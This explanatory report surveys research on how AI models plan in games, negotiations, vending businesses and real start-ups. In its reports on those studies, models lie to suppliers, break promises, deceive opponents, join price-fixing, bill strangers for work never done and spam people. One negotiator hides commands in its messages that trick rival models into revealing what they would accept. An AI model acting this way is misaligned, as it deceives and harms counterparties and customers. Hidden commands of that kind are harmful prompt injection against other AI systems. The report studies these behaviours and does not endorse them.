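The small models often chose poorly among actions they could already take. Mistral-Small told its units to stay where they were in 58.9 per cent of its orders, which mostly wasted the turn. The researchers rewrote the instructions three times, urging attack more strongly each time, and the figure fell to 24.1 per cent. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three out of ten. It could already attack, but it needed a person to tell it that attacking was usually right. A planner with an unfamiliar goal may have nobody to give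 it that kind of advice.

Adding negotiation also narrowed the gap between two of the strongest models. Without negotiation, o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but with it o3 led by only 0.65, a lead that could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, its diplomacy weakened its strategy, an effect that testing either skill alone would not have shown.

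Four models that the researchers studied more closely broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average. They most often broke promises to join an attack or support another player's units. But the count includes failures to act, so some promises may have been broken by accident, through forgetting or an invalid order.

The games provide little evidence about how models do against adaptable opponents, because the same weak model played all six opponents. In other games, Kimi-K2 became much less aggressive when it faced stronger models.

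### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's move, then choose a public statement and a private action, which did not have to match.

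The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games and lost them all, but it became far more aggressive when a deadline meant certain defeat. It played only 12 games. If its six wins had fallen at random, all six would have come in deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

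The models tried to deceive each other with some skill. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its statements 84 per cent of the time. Once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of these moves but never adjusted.

They also adapted badly to GPT-5.2. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the nineteenth, when Gemini had predicted a conventional mobilisation. In another, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted another empty threat. A strategy that wins against these models might fail against people who learn from being tricked once.

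Eight of the options involved conceding something, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Payne suggests that training may make escalating easier for models to learn than conceding, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Either would be a serious weakness in a planner, because good strategists sometimes retreat.

The skills were hardly new to the models, since Cold War strategists wrote at length about crises like these. The rules also told the models when to assess, forecast and decide, so the games don't show whether they would have organised their thinking this way unprompted. The games involved almost no logistics, because players didn't have to feed an army or find fuel.

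Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, ran less formal exercises in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini responded to each other's moves. The evidence, which Mazarr calls anecdotal in *AI as Strategist* (2026), suggests that AI strategists might trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and that models aware of the danger of escalation could still get drawn into it. At that speed, a detailed plan might be out of date within hours, and success would depend more on how well the model revised the plan than on how good it was at the start.

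### Bargaining

The largest test of negotiation, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), had 253 people from more than 50 countries choose the strategies by writing instructions for AI negotiators. All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions. The negotiators held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease or the terms of a job. The lease and the job each involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

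AI negotiators told to be warm reached more deals but got less from each one. Those told to be dominant got more from the deals they made. Human negotiators show much the same pattern.

Before negotiating, the model in the best all-round entry had to work out its objectives, decide what each item was worth, set a walk-away price, consider what the other side wanted and compare possible strategies. The entry reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for the total value of its deals and the 93rd for the value it kept for itself.

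This is decent evidence that written advice on negotiation contains usable skills, because the procedure comes from standard textbooks and even a small model could follow it. But a person chose the procedure, and the same model did much worse with other people's instructions, so textbook knowledge was not enough to make it prepare properly on its own.

Another entry claimed the most value for itself by hiding commands in its messages that tricked rival models into revealing what they would accept. People wouldn't fall for this, so the result is little evidence of how well the entry would bargain with them. The tricked models also rated the negotiations poorly, which put the entry in the bottom 4 per cent on that measure. Each pair of negotiators met only once, so a tricked model couldn't be more careful the next time.

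### A simulated year in business

Running a shop requires more logistics. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending-machine business in which a model has to find suppliers, negotiate, order stock and set prices. *Vending-Bench* (2025), the paper on the first version, describes each task as very simple but reports that models often got worse over long runs. Every model went badly off course in some runs, and running out of memory did not explain these failures.

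In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which is harder than the first version, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge or swap one product for another, deliveries arrive late, and reliable suppliers go out of business. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In September 2026, three newer models played the game alone and then ran machines at the same location. The table shows their results, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), alongside those of three other models.

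| Model | Average final balance, alone | Average final balance, competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

The best models can now keep working through the kind of long task that earlier models failed at. Andon Labs found that they used their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding another supplier.

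Models still seem far from the best possible result. Epoch AI's guide *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The estimate is a calculation, though, and actual shopkeepers might do worse. The top score has been rising by about $820 a month. At that rate models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, but the rate could easily change.

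All three of the newer models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. It added that the distributor had just closed, which would have made the claim hard to check. In another run, it claimed to be already paying a discounted price that its supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up on purpose.

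Competition also led to price-fixing. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in that round. Opus 5.5 later considered joining such schemes about thirty times and always refused.

Rivals in these games can see each other's prices and adapt to them. But the business is ordinary. The instructions include the goal and a direction to buy popular products from wholesalers, and the software supplies email, storage and note-taking tools. A model has to decide when to use each skill, but it doesn't have to work out which skills running a vending machine requires.

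### A shop with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it for about a month in spring 2025 under the name Claudius. The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, concludes that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and quickly located two sellers of a Dutch chocolate milk. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It charged $3 for a cola that staff could get free from a neighboring fridge, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

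Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes. An employee asked why it gave a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. For about a day it also claimed to be a human who would deliver goods in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much better business. Newer models ran it, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. New software let Claudius track customers and see what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made its prices higher and its delivery dates more realistic. As with the negotiators, people had identified a step the model was skipping and instructed it to include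 that step.

A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less help. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and so shared many weaknesses.

Unlike the simulated suppliers, the customers kept inventing new ways to exploit the shop once pressing for discounts became less effective. One staff member persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the post. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until somebody told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. They hadn't taken the law into account, although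 it was probably in their training data.

People still carried the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of trouble, but the arrangement was good enough to expand. By August 2025, AI agents were managing seven machines in various offices, with total sales of more than $14,000 before costs, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

### Businesses from nothing

People chose the business in the vending tests, but models had to think of their own in a test that started on 30 November 2026. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece. The models had bank accounts, web hosting, email and the ability to create more agents. The rules, which Faisal (2026) lists in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, banned unsolicited sales messages, required delivery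 within 24 hours and excluded products that a customer could get simply by asking a chatbot.

After 77 hours, all 15 companies had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per company | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130, $311 |

*AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that AI models opened 15 real companies and none made a profit. Astra came first because it spent the least. According to Andon Labs, Astra concluded, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice. One of Claude's companies offered same-day printing of funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503.

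Few human founders make a profit within four days, so the losses are weak evidence that the models were bad at business. The ranking is even weaker evidence of their ability, because it rewarded a model for not trying. But the test comes closer than the others to showing whether models can choose the skills they need, since nobody told them what to sell or how to find customers. By that measure, Claude's 11 sales are a modest success.

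Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an earlier and rougher test in which seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job-seekers' email addresses and spammed them so aggressively that one recipient complained in public.

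Qwen had found a way around an obstacle, which is a kind of planning, but a very poor one because it didn't account for how strangers would react to a bill for work they had never ordered.

### Professional work

Models do better when a client describes the job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

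That is a very large improvement in 13 months, and it shows that models can combine skills well enough to finish many whole projects. However, the projects are established kinds of work, the client says what to produce, and nobody is trying to make the project fail.

The results were less impressive by one employer's standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met the group's standard for its own employees on any task, even though Fable and Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI ability. Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 82 when graded by hand. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

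The models' weaknesses were mostly in judgment. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, kept to their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This is a particular problem for long plans, because a model that overrates its own draft is less likely to find the mistakes in it.

### Good plans and good results

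Most of these tests measure planning and execution together, so when a model fails, it can be hard to tell whether the plan or the execution was bad. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) separated the two in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. An earlier study had found that experts judged a language model's research ideas to be more novel than those of human researchers. Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written by a person or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

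Scores for the models' ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which erased the models' earlier lead. The human ideas now scored slightly higher on many measures. The same pool of researchers carried out both kinds of idea, so differences in their skill can't easily explain this. Some of the trouble was therefore already in the plans, where expert readers had failed to see it, and execution is not the only obstacle.

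The ideas came from a 2024 model, and the topics were all in language technology, a field that models' training data covered heavily. Newer models may well have better ideas. But the experiment is a reason not to judge any model's relief plan by how convincing it looks to experts.

Advice to real businesses has had mixed results too. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, and the rest received an ordinary business guide. After about five months, access to the adviser had made no difference on average to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained about 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse.

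These owners faced real competitors and customers, and they had to decide which problems to ask about and which suggestions to follow. The stronger owners may have been better at telling good advice from bad. If relief work is similar, an experienced coordinator would benefit from a model's plan, while a beginner might follow the parts an expert would reject.
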